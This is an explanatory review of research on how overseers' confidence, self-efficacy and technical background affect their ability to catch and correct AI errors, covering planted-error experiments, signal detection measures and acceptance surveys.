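# How overseers' confidence and technical background affect human oversight of AI outputs

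## What does overseeing an AI output involve, and what do confidence and background mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one or more people supervise an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An overseer's task is to judge an AI output and accept, correct or reject it. Overseers include a radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked up, and a programmer who reviews the work of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a whole task after a single instruction. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, note that organisations using such systems must assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People also oversee AI outside high-risk settings. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good"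 Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors review students' conversations with an AI, predicts that a wider range of people will commonly oversee AI in less critical tasks.

It is harder than it looks to establish whether people who feel confident with AI tools and have a technical background are better at overseeing AI outputs, though they seem a natural choice for the work. "Confidence" and "background" each cover several different things, and more of the research on them measures what people believe about themselves than how many errors they catch.

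### One review, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a function that adds up a member's charges, which can be approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code passes the automated checks, but it ignores refunds when it should subtract them, so the member's balance comes out too high.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used this billing task as one of six short Python exercises for 36 participants. The agent's code was correct in some exercises, but in others it contained an error that the researchers had planted to see who would find it. The instructions warned participants that the automated checks covered only basic functionality. The researchers traced what participants did in the 71 cases where those checks missed the planted error.

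Overseers first decide whether to check an output at all. In six of the 71 cases, the participant relied on the automated checks and did no further checking.

Participants who went further had to look for evidence, and most of the failures began at this step. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 40 they tested a risk that the task's requirements raised, though in five of these it was the wrong risk. For example, testing the billing function with cancelled charges is sensible but would not reveal the error. Testing it with an approved charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in 35 cases.

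Overseers still have to use the evidence to judge the output. In five of the 35 cases, participants saw the telling result but did not understand what it meant. In four more, they recognised the error but failed to correct the output. Including two errors they repaired by another route, participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%).

In nine cases, participants failed at the verdict or the repair, while in about half they never found evidence that revealed the error. For short tasks like these, knowing where to look seems to be the hard part. The difficulty depends a good deal on the particular error. Participants fixed 75% of the planted errors in the billing task and 8% in the most difficult task.

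One participant remarked that the exercises felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work. Professional developers also describe checking more when the stakes are higher. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company. One reads and approves every line that goes into a larger system. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration. Most seldom watched the agent while it worked, and put their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. When the agent corrected a fault, developers felt they had to review everything again because the fix might have altered other parts of the code.

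### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions require it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it.

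Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Their example is software that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist monitors its outputs and notices a false alarm or a missed bleed, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the software, and changes the report. The programmer's steps fit this loop closely. The framework also covers slower kinds of oversight, such as a safety officer tracking the software's error patterns across many patients, but researchers have mostly studied confidence and background in cases where one person judges one output.

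In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the least demanding aim of oversight is for a person to take over when the system fails. A more demanding aim is to detect errors. The most demanding is synergy, in which people override wrong outputs and trust right ones, so that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Oversight quality, meaning how well an overseer catches and corrects wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone, falls towards the demanding end of this range.

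Approving an output does not by itself amount to oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. A person acts as a gate when the process cannot produce a result without their contribution, and as a switch when the process would run anyway but they can redirect it. On their account, oversight in the legal sense is a form of switch, and it requires the person to be prepared and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* likewise holds that someone who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux acknowledge that in practice one person often has both roles. In the programming experiment, for example, participants had to hand over the code themselves and were also the only people who could notice the missing refunds.

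### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who oversees an AI that assesses university applications may need no more than the right to disregard its recommendation. A broken stop button gives no causal power at all.
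- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. It need not be perfect knowledge.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer with racist views who deliberately marks down applicants of colour could meet the other three conditions and still fail this one.

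Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of four conditions. They think it makes the conditions more likely to hold, since a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it.

Background most directly affects epistemic access. In one of their examples, a physician with long experience of a disease is better placed to notice that a system has misdiagnosed it. They think subject expertise can sometimes also add causal power. Technical skill plausibly does the same, because a programmer who has spotted a fault still has to get it repaired. Training could help with all four conditions.

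Sterz and colleagues do not include confidence in their table of factors, but it could matter in at least two ways. Someone who doubts their own ability may see a fault and hesitate to overrule the AI; Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act, along with authority and skill, as part of an overseer's capability to intervene. Someone who thinks highly of the AI may stop checking its outputs, and so lose the epistemic access that their knowledge would otherwise give them. These effects are expected from reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues did not set out to measure how large they are. A more confident or better-qualified overseer will also change little if the interface allows no override or if they have only seconds per case.

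### Kinds of confidence, kinds of background

Studies often conflate three beliefs. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a given kind of task, such as reviewing code that an agent has written. Self-confidence is how sure they are of their own answer or verdict in a particular case, such as their verdict that a billing function is right. Confidence in the AI is how likely they think it is that the AI is right. They might believe, for example, that the agent rarely makes mistakes on this kind of task. One of these beliefs can easily be strong while another is weak. A novice may have little faith in their own reviewing but still feel certain that the billing function is right, purely because they trust the agent.

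In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Asking about the two kinds of confidence separately is useful because a single question about "confidence" would have blended these opposite associations. The survey relied on workers' accounts of their own thinking, so it does not show whether they caught more errors.

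Lee and colleagues use "self-confidence" to mean confidence in doing the task at hand, which is close to self-efficacy. Dissanayake and colleagues measured self-confidence in a case by asking participants after each exercise how confident they were that the final solution met every requirement. The agent had written most of the code, so a high rating could reflect confidence in one's own review, in the agent, or in both. How far such ratings can be trusted depends on calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right.

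"Background" can also mean several things. Technical skill is the ability to program, work with data or build AI systems. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and how they fail. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field that the output is about, such as radiology or law. A senior radiologist may have deep subject expertise but no technical skill, while the engineer who built her software may be unable to read a scan. Gaube and colleagues want oversight to include both developers, who would watch technical performance, and subject experts, who would judge outputs. They add that overseers increasingly need to understand how models behave and err.

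Code is a special case because technical skill is also the subject expertise. A programmer catches an agent's mistake partly by knowing Python, just as a lawyer catches a bad citation by knowing the law. A study of programmers reviewing code therefore doesn't establish that they would be good overseers of medical or legal outputs.

Experience with AI tools differs from AI literacy, because a person can use an agent every day and never learn where it fails. In the programming experiment, participants who rated their Python skills higher fixed more of the planted errors, but those with more experience of agentic tools did not. Experience may still turn into AI literacy for some users, but only if they notice the agent's failures. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that familiarity with what the agent gets wrong, and what it nearly always gets right, helped in guiding it.

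### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The programmer who hands over the billing function with its refunds missing has over-relied on the agent. Lee and colleagues point out that the term does not cover every lapse of judgment. For example, someone who settles for a correct but mediocre draft may not have thought very hard, but they have not over-relied on the AI, because the draft is correct.

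Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. A radiologist under-relies on software when she dismisses its correct warning of a bleed because she is sure of her own reading. Sterz and colleagues mention excessive confidence in one's own abilities and too little trust in the system as causes. An overseer can always reduce over-reliance by rejecting more outputs, but this risks more under-reliance. Telling wrong outputs from right ones is a separate ability, which researchers call sensitivity.

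Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. An admissions officer shows it if she reads the AI's ranking and never opens the applications. The term describes how a person reaches a decision, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe decisions that turned out wrong. The officer's decisions may be good as long as the ranking is good. Sterz and colleagues observe that the bias is most likely with reliable systems, where it is rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

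### Two rival expectations

One might expect confident, technically trained people to check AI outputs better, because they know where an output is likely to fail, can build a test that would show the failure, and are willing to overrule the AI. The programming experiment is consistent with the part about skill, though participants rated their own Python ability. The survey by Lee and colleagues is consistent with the part about confidence, but it relies on workers' own accounts of their thinking.

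The other expectation is that such people check less, because success with a tool gives them reasons to stop. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it to work on its own once it was clearly doing a good job. Technical people also have more ways to reassure themselves. Some of the experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same inference that leads to errors in the billing task.

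Both expectations could be true, of different people or of different beliefs in the same person. A skilled programmer may know which test to run but trust the agent too much to run it. People can also catch more errors without checking more often. Participants in the programming experiment worked in two rounds and saw their results in between. They went beyond the automated checks in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, yet the share of planted errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They improved most clearly at recognising and repairing errors. Counting checks would not have shown this improvement, though practice and differences between the tasks may explain some of it.

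## How is the quality of oversight measured?

Scoring an overseer requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In everyday work usually nobody knows this, so researchers run experiments in which they plant the errors.

There are several ways to score the participants' verdicts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, describes oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer and colleagues likewise suggest comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. This comparison shows whether an oversight arrangement works, but if it doesn't, the comparison cannot show whether the overseers failed to recognise errors or recognised them and seldom objected.

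Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well overseers distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they judge any output faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments that used it to score people as they checked information an AI had extracted.

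### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory covers any task in which someone has to tell two kinds of cases apart using uncertain evidence. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example whether a listener had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how researchers have since applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

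In oversight, the "signal" is a wrong output. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, approving one is a miss, and flagging a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

Neither rate means much alone. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test with 25 faces, all of which the participant has already seen. Someone who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score, even if they remember none of the faces. Similarly, an overseer who flags every output will catch every error, so an experiment on oversight has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

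According to the theory, each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The overseer flags any output that looks more suspicious than some threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms, the overseer has to become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

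Two numbers describe this picture. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average wrong output and the average right output on the scale of suspicion. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

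The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

A d' of 0 means the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a higher d' means they can do so more reliably. The overseer tends to flag outputs when c is negative and to approve them when c is positive. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

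### Two overseers who are equally good at telling right from wrong

Suppose an AI system summarises 100 hospital letters and gets 20 of the summaries wrong. Two overseers each check all 100. Overseer A flags 16 of the wrong summaries and 24 of the right ones. Overseer B flags 8 of the wrong summaries and 4 of the right ones.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (wrong, flagged) | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
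| Misses (wrong, approved) | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms (right, flagged) | 24 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Right summaries approved | 56 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Verdicts that are right | 72% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Response bias, c | −0.16 | 0.95 |

Applying z to A's hit rate of 80% gives 0.842, and applying it to A's false-alarm rate of 30% gives −0.524. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a d' of about 1.37. B's rates of 40% and 5% convert to −0.253 and −1.645, which gives a d' of about 1.39. The two overseers can tell wrong summaries from right ones about equally well, but a summary has to look more suspicious before B flags it. An overseer with A's hit rate and B's false-alarm rate would have a d' of about 2.49.

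A manager who ranked the two by accuracy would choose B, whose verdicts are right 84% of the time compared with 72% for A, even though B lets through three times as many errors. Accuracy favors approval here because most of the summaries are right. Someone who approved all 100 without reading them would score 80%, which is higher than A's score.

Counting only the errors caught misleads in the opposite direction. If B took a course and then performed exactly as A does, B would catch 16 errors instead of 8. The course would look successful, but B would be no better at recognising an error than before. Similarly, if people who feel confident catch more errors, they may be better at spotting them or just more willing to object. Telling which requires counting their false alarms too.

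### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

Which overseer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, A's mistakes do 4M + 24F in total and B's do 12M + 4F. A is therefore the better overseer whenever a miss does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

For hospital letters, this condition seems easy to meet. A missed error could put a patient on the wrong dose, while a false alarm might take a colleague a few minutes to check against the original letter. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A's mistakes add up to 64 units and B's to 124. For summaries of routine office memos, the two kinds of mistake might be equally bad, and then B is preferable, with 16 units to A's 28.

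The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. It is small if a second person reviews the output, but it can be large if flagged output is discarded or if the overseer "corrects" an accurate summary and introduces a mistake.

How rare errors are matters just as much. Suppose the AI improves until only 2 summaries in 100 are wrong, and both overseers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. Per 100 summaries, B would then miss less than one more error than A, while A would raise about 25 more false alarms. A would be the better choice only if a miss did at least about 31 times as much harm as a false alarm. An overseer whose threshold suited one system may therefore flag far too much or far too little when a new system has a different error rate.

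An organisation may be able to change a person's threshold without replacing the person. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how researchers traced radiologists' disagreements about the same X-rays partly to different response biases. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. In another of their examples, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold drifts. Trying to sharpen the inspectors' eyesight or attention would therefore fail.

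### Where d' can mislead

d' separates sensitivity from bias only if the overseer's impressions of right and wrong outputs each follow a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the second assumption particularly doubtful. AI errors could easily violate it, since some wrong outputs are glaring and others look perfect, which would make the curve for wrong outputs wider. In that case, d' changes when the threshold moves, even if the overseer's ability stays the same.

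Researchers cannot tell from yes-or-no verdicts whether the assumptions hold, so many ask for a rating, such as how strongly the overseer agrees with an output on a scale from 1 to 5. They can then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible threshold and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the assumptions hold, A and B in the example both have an AUC of about 0.83.

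A more ordinary problem is that d' is imprecise when it is based on few errors. Had A caught one more of the 20 errors, A's d' would have risen from 1.37 to 1.56, so the gap of 0.02 between A and B is too small to be meaningful. If an overseer catches all 20, d' can't be calculated, because a rate of 100% converts to infinity. Researchers usually adjust the rate slightly, for instance to 19.5 out of 20. Wixted advises redesigning the experiment if many participants catch every error, because the task is probably too easy or too short.

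### Switching to right advice and holding out against wrong advice

Research on AI-assisted decisions has its own terms, some of which correspond to measures from signal detection. Over-reliance corresponds to the miss rate, which is 20% for A and 60% for B, and under-reliance corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered a question themselves, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. Recording the first answer lets researchers distinguish people who switched to the AI's wrong answer from people who had already made the same mistake.

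Two measures make use of this:

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person holds out.

For example, a radiologist might read 100 scans for bleeding before she sees the software's results. On 12 scans she is wrong and the software is right, and she switches to its answer on 9 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On 8 scans she is right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. She and the software agree on the other 80 scans, so those don't show how she handles a conflict. She has to do well on both measures, because always adopting the software's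 answer would give her a relative AI reliance of 100% but a relative self-reliance of 0%.

Raees and Papangelis also found that some measures in use ignore whether the AI's advice was right. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people who first disagreed with the AI change their decision to match it. Both measure how much influence the AI has. High agreement may be sensible when the AI is nearly always right, but neither measure shows whether a person spots the cases where it is wrong.

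The relative measures require an initial answer from the overseer, but a programmer who reviews an agent's code has not normally written her own version first, so hit and false-alarm rates suit her work better. The experiments behind the relative measures also provide little evidence about professional overseers so far, because 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers. Most used tasks with one correct answer, whereas a generated report may be right in some places and wrong in others.

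### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers measure overconfidence by asking people how sure they are of each verdict, then taking their average confidence and subtracting the percentage of verdicts they got right. An overseer who is 85% sure on average and right 72% of the time is overconfident by 13 percentage points. An overseer who is 80% sure on average and right 84% of the time is underconfident by 4 points.

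Someone who is overconfident about difficult summaries and underconfident about easy ones may still have an average overconfidence of zero. The average also doesn't show whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose two overseers are both right 72% of the time and both 72% confident on average. The first reports 72% for every verdict. The second averages 80% on verdicts that turn out right and about 51% on verdicts that turn out wrong. Neither is overconfident on average, but only the second overseer's doubts are useful, because a colleague could find many of the mistakes by rechecking the low-confidence verdicts.

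Wixted calls this relationship between confidence and accuracy metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers can express it as an area under a curve too, in this case the chance that an overseer was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The first overseer would score 0.5, no better than chance.

An overseer can have high sensitivity to errors and low metacognitive sensitivity, or the reverse. A person can catch most wrong outputs without knowing which of their own verdicts are unreliable. Someone who catches few may still know when they are guessing, and can then ask for help.

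### Noticing an error and changing the result

Langer and colleagues list measures of intervention separately from measures of detection because flagging an error does not fix it. The intervention measures include whether overseers override erroneous outputs and how long a problem takes to resolve.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both what people noticed and what they did next. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers recruited 12 people from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience, to act as experts. The experts first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw each AI score with its reasoning, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their earlier score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with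 false ones at least two points away from the original. They told the experts in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

The analysis covers 26 planted errors and 80 scores that the AI had got right. If a low agreement rating counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. By the formulas above, these rates give a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. These figures are rough because they pool 12 people who may have used different thresholds, but they place the group nearer to Overseer B than to Overseer A, because the experts seldom objected and usually had good reason when they did. The area under the curve was 0.77. The experts noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points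 off.

The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. These rates are so close that the revisions alone give little sign that the experts could tell the two apart. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating.

The experts could revise only their own scores, not the AI's. An expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 could disagree with the AI and rightly leave the 4 unchanged. The low revision rate therefore does not prove that the experts failed to act on what they noticed. It does show that people can detect an error without revising a score, so a study that measures only detection or only revision cannot establish the other. The failed repairs in the programming experiment are a clearer example of detection without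 correction.

The answer key in *EduPanel* is also open to question because a single researcher set the correct scores and could see the AI's comments while doing so. When Dong and colleagues rebuilt the key in four other ways using only the experts' blind scores, the area under the curve stayed at 0.77 or 0.78, so the finding on detection does not depend on that researcher's judgment. But experts can also be wrong. In one video on cell division, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation at first, while the AI flagged it. If the experts' view had been the only standard, the AI's correct warning would have counted as a mistake.

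The researchers also excluded planted errors that participants could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer to them, but it removed the errors that subject expertise should help most in finding.

### What questionnaires of trust and intention cannot show

Asking people to rate an AI system is much easier than planting errors in its outputs. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured behaviour and also collected ratings of, for example, trust in the system, its usefulness, or confidence in a decision. Surveys of technology acceptance often collect only ratings.

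A questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure beliefs such as a person's self-efficacy or whether a tool seems easy to use, because researchers more or less have to ask. It is a problem when researchers treat the answers as a sign of how well the person would oversee the tool.

A general trust rating gives one number per person, but oversight quality depends on whether that person treats right and wrong outputs differently. Overseers A and B could both rate their trust in the summarising system at 5 out of 7, and each rating would cover the 80 right summaries and the 20 wrong ones alike. Researchers also can't judge whether a rating is too high or too low unless they know how often the system is right. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and that others rely on a system they distrust because they have to.

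Stated intentions have a similar weakness. A person who ticks "I intend to check the AI's outputs carefully" may be sincere and may even do it, but the questionnaire cannot measure whether they would look in the right place or recognise an error if they saw it.

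## What do technology acceptance studies show about self-efficacy and ease of use?

Much of the evidence on self-efficacy and ease of use comes from studies of technology acceptance, which try to explain why people take up some tools and ignore others. Researchers usually ask people about their beliefs and intentions, and some also record whether people later use the tool. They seldom record whether users notice when the tool is wrong.

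### The acceptance model and UTAUT

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989, explains people's decisions to use a computer system mainly by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much a person believes a tool will improve their work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they believe using it will take. Davis wrote a short questionnaire for each belief, and researchers now use both questionnaires to study AI.

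Later researchers often put self-efficacy at the start, which gives a chain:

self-efficacy → perceived ease of use → perceived usefulness → intention to use → use

Suppose a radiologist expects a scan-reading tool to be easy to use because she believes she is good with new software. An easy tool will take her little time, which makes it seem more useful, so she intends to use it and probably does. Ease can also affect her intention directly, since she may try a tool simply because it is no trouble.

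In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others to form the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). They called usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease of use "effort expectancy". They also added social influence, which is whether people who matter to the user think they should use the tool, and facilitating conditions, which are practical support such as training or a help desk. The strength of these influences varies with the user's age and other factors. UTAUT doesn't include a direct effect of self-efficacy on the intention to use a tool, because Venkatesh and colleagues expected effort expectancy to account for its influence.

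Recent studies of AI have treated self-efficacy either as a predictor of people's beliefs about AI or as something that changes how strongly those beliefs are linked to acceptance. Shao, Nah and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards AI-Enabled Technologies*, surveyed 1,252 Americans and found that self-efficacy was linked to beliefs about the technology partly through people's views of how ethical AI is. Di Stefano, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists*, surveyed 71 people working in radiology. Favourable views of AI were more strongly linked to acceptance among people with low self-efficacy than among those with high self-efficacy, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The outcomes in these two surveys were attitudes, acceptance and stress, so neither directly shows how self-efficacy relates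 to oversight.

### A survey about verifying health advice

Alhur and Alnasser (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*, came closer to oversight by asking people whether they would check what an AI told them. Between March and June 2025 they surveyed 487 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used a system such as ChatGPT for health questions. Participants rated three things about themselves and their experience:

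- technology self-efficacy, meaning confidence in using and judging digital tools
- eHealth literacy, meaning how well they think they can find and judge health information online
- cognitive load, meaning how complex and tiring they find the AI's answers.

They also rated their intention to verify the AI's advice before acting on it and their intention to simply follow it. Alhur and Alnasser then estimated how strongly each of the other ratings predicted each intention.

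| | Intention to verify | Intention to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Technology self-efficacy | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| eHealth literacy | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Cognitive load | −0.27 | 0.29 |

These numbers are standardised path coefficients. The 0.25 means that if two people have the same eHealth literacy and cognitive load, but one is a standard deviation higher in self-efficacy, that person's intention to verify will on average be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, or roughly 0.2 points on the survey's five-point scales. The plain correlation between self-efficacy and intention to verify is larger, at 0.41, because people with high self-efficacy also tended to report higher literacy and lower load, which are also associated with a stronger intention to verify.

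Self-efficacy also weakened the link between cognitive load and intention to verify (interaction coefficient 0.10). The coefficient from load to intention was −0.27 for people with average self-efficacy, −0.17 for people one standard deviation above average, and −0.37 for people one standard deviation below. Confident people still intended to verify less when they found the AI's answers demanding, but the drop was less than half as steep as for unconfident people.

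One result in Alhur and Alnasser's study probably has the wrong sign. They estimated an indirect path in which higher literacy lowers cognitive load, and lower load raises the intention to verify. An indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path. Literacy and load have a correlation of −0.41, and the coefficient from load to the intention to verify is −0.27, so the indirect effect should be positive. Alhur and Alnasser print −0.09 but describe a positive effect in words, which suggests that the right figure is +0.09. If so, literacy's total effect on the intention to verify, direct and indirect, is 0.45 rather than 0.27.

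### What the questions asked

The survey's appendix, *Descriptive Statistics of Responses to eHEALS, ICL, ECL, and TSE Scales*, lists every question. The technology self-efficacy scale covers more than general confidence with computers, since one of its eight items is about whether participants can compare AI information with other sources. Someone who agrees with this is likely to agree, later in the survey, that they would check AI advice against another source. Some of the link between self-efficacy and verifying may therefore come from asking nearly the same question twice. In response to another item, about 75% agreed that they can identify errors in AI-generated advice, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

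The answers about intentions also may not reflect what participants would do. While 86.5% of participants agreed that they would check the AI's advice with another reliable source before acting, 43.8% agreed that they would rely on it without consulting other sources "if it sounds correct". These percentages add up to 130%, so at least 30% of participants agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of different situations, such as a serious illness and a mild cold. But wrong advice from a chatbot often sounds correct, and people who check only what sounds wrong would miss it.

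A further problem is shared-method bias. When people answer every question in one sitting, anything that influences all their answers creates correlations between them. For example, some participants may want to appear responsible. If this wish accounted for a fifth of the variation in self-efficacy scores and a fifth in intention to verify, it would produce a correlation of 0.20 between the two even if they were otherwise unrelated. It could explain the Saudi results, since a responsible person would agree to verify AI advice and decline to follow it. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain them, because people with high self-efficacy agreed less with the statements about following AI advice. Alhur and Alnasser acknowledge that shared-method bias is possible.

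Alhur and Alnasser also acknowledge that a cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, cannot establish causes. The direction of each path comes from their theory. Confidence plausibly leads people to verify AI advice, but people who often verify it may also become confident by doing so, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations. The sample is another reason for caution. Alhur and Alnasser recruited participants through social media, WhatsApp groups and mailing lists, and 68% were men and 74% had a degree.

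### From intention to errors caught

Even if self-efficacy does make people intend to verify, they still have to follow through, and their checks have to find errors. The Saudi survey measured neither step, but hypothetical values can illustrate how large the overall effect might be.

Suppose the coefficient from intention to checking is 0.5 and the coefficient from checking to detecting errors is 0.3. The implied effect of self-efficacy on detection is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.04, where 0.25 is the coefficient from self-efficacy to intention. Suppose also that each overseer faces 20 errors and that the number they catch has a standard deviation of 3. An overseer whose self-efficacy is one standard deviation higher would catch about 0.11 more errors. Replacing nine overseers with people who are that much more confident would catch about one more of the 180 errors they face.

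| Intention to checking (invented) | Checking to detection (invented) | Implied effect of self-efficacy on detection | Extra errors caught out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The effect stays small even with generous values, because each link weaker than 1 reduces it. The link from checking to detection may be weak, since participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues nearly always did some checking of their own but left most of the errors unfixed.

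This calculation covers only one way self-efficacy can affect how many errors people catch. The overall effect would be larger if confident people are also more skilled, and could be negative if confidence makes them stop searching too early.

### Who says they check, and who trusts the results

The largest of these surveys to ask about checking comes from Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public information campaigns. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, income and other characteristics. An open question covered whether people check what generative AI gives them. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always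 do, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

People mean different things by "checking." A quarter of respondents mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as a search engine. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may not check when the errors are hard to notice.

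In the same study, people who found generative AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of highly trusting its results, compared with people who did not find it useful. Odds are the number of people who highly trust the results divided by the number who don't. If 10% of people who did not find AI useful highly trusted its results, an odds ratio of 21 would imply that about 70% of those who found it very or extremely useful did, which is 7 times the share, not 21 times. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 54.

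People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of expecting it to make mistakes often, compared with people unfamiliar with it, but also 2.3 times the odds of highly trusting its results. Someone can know that AI makes many mistakes and still consider most of its answers good enough. People who found AI very useful also trusted it more, but they expected fewer mistakes.

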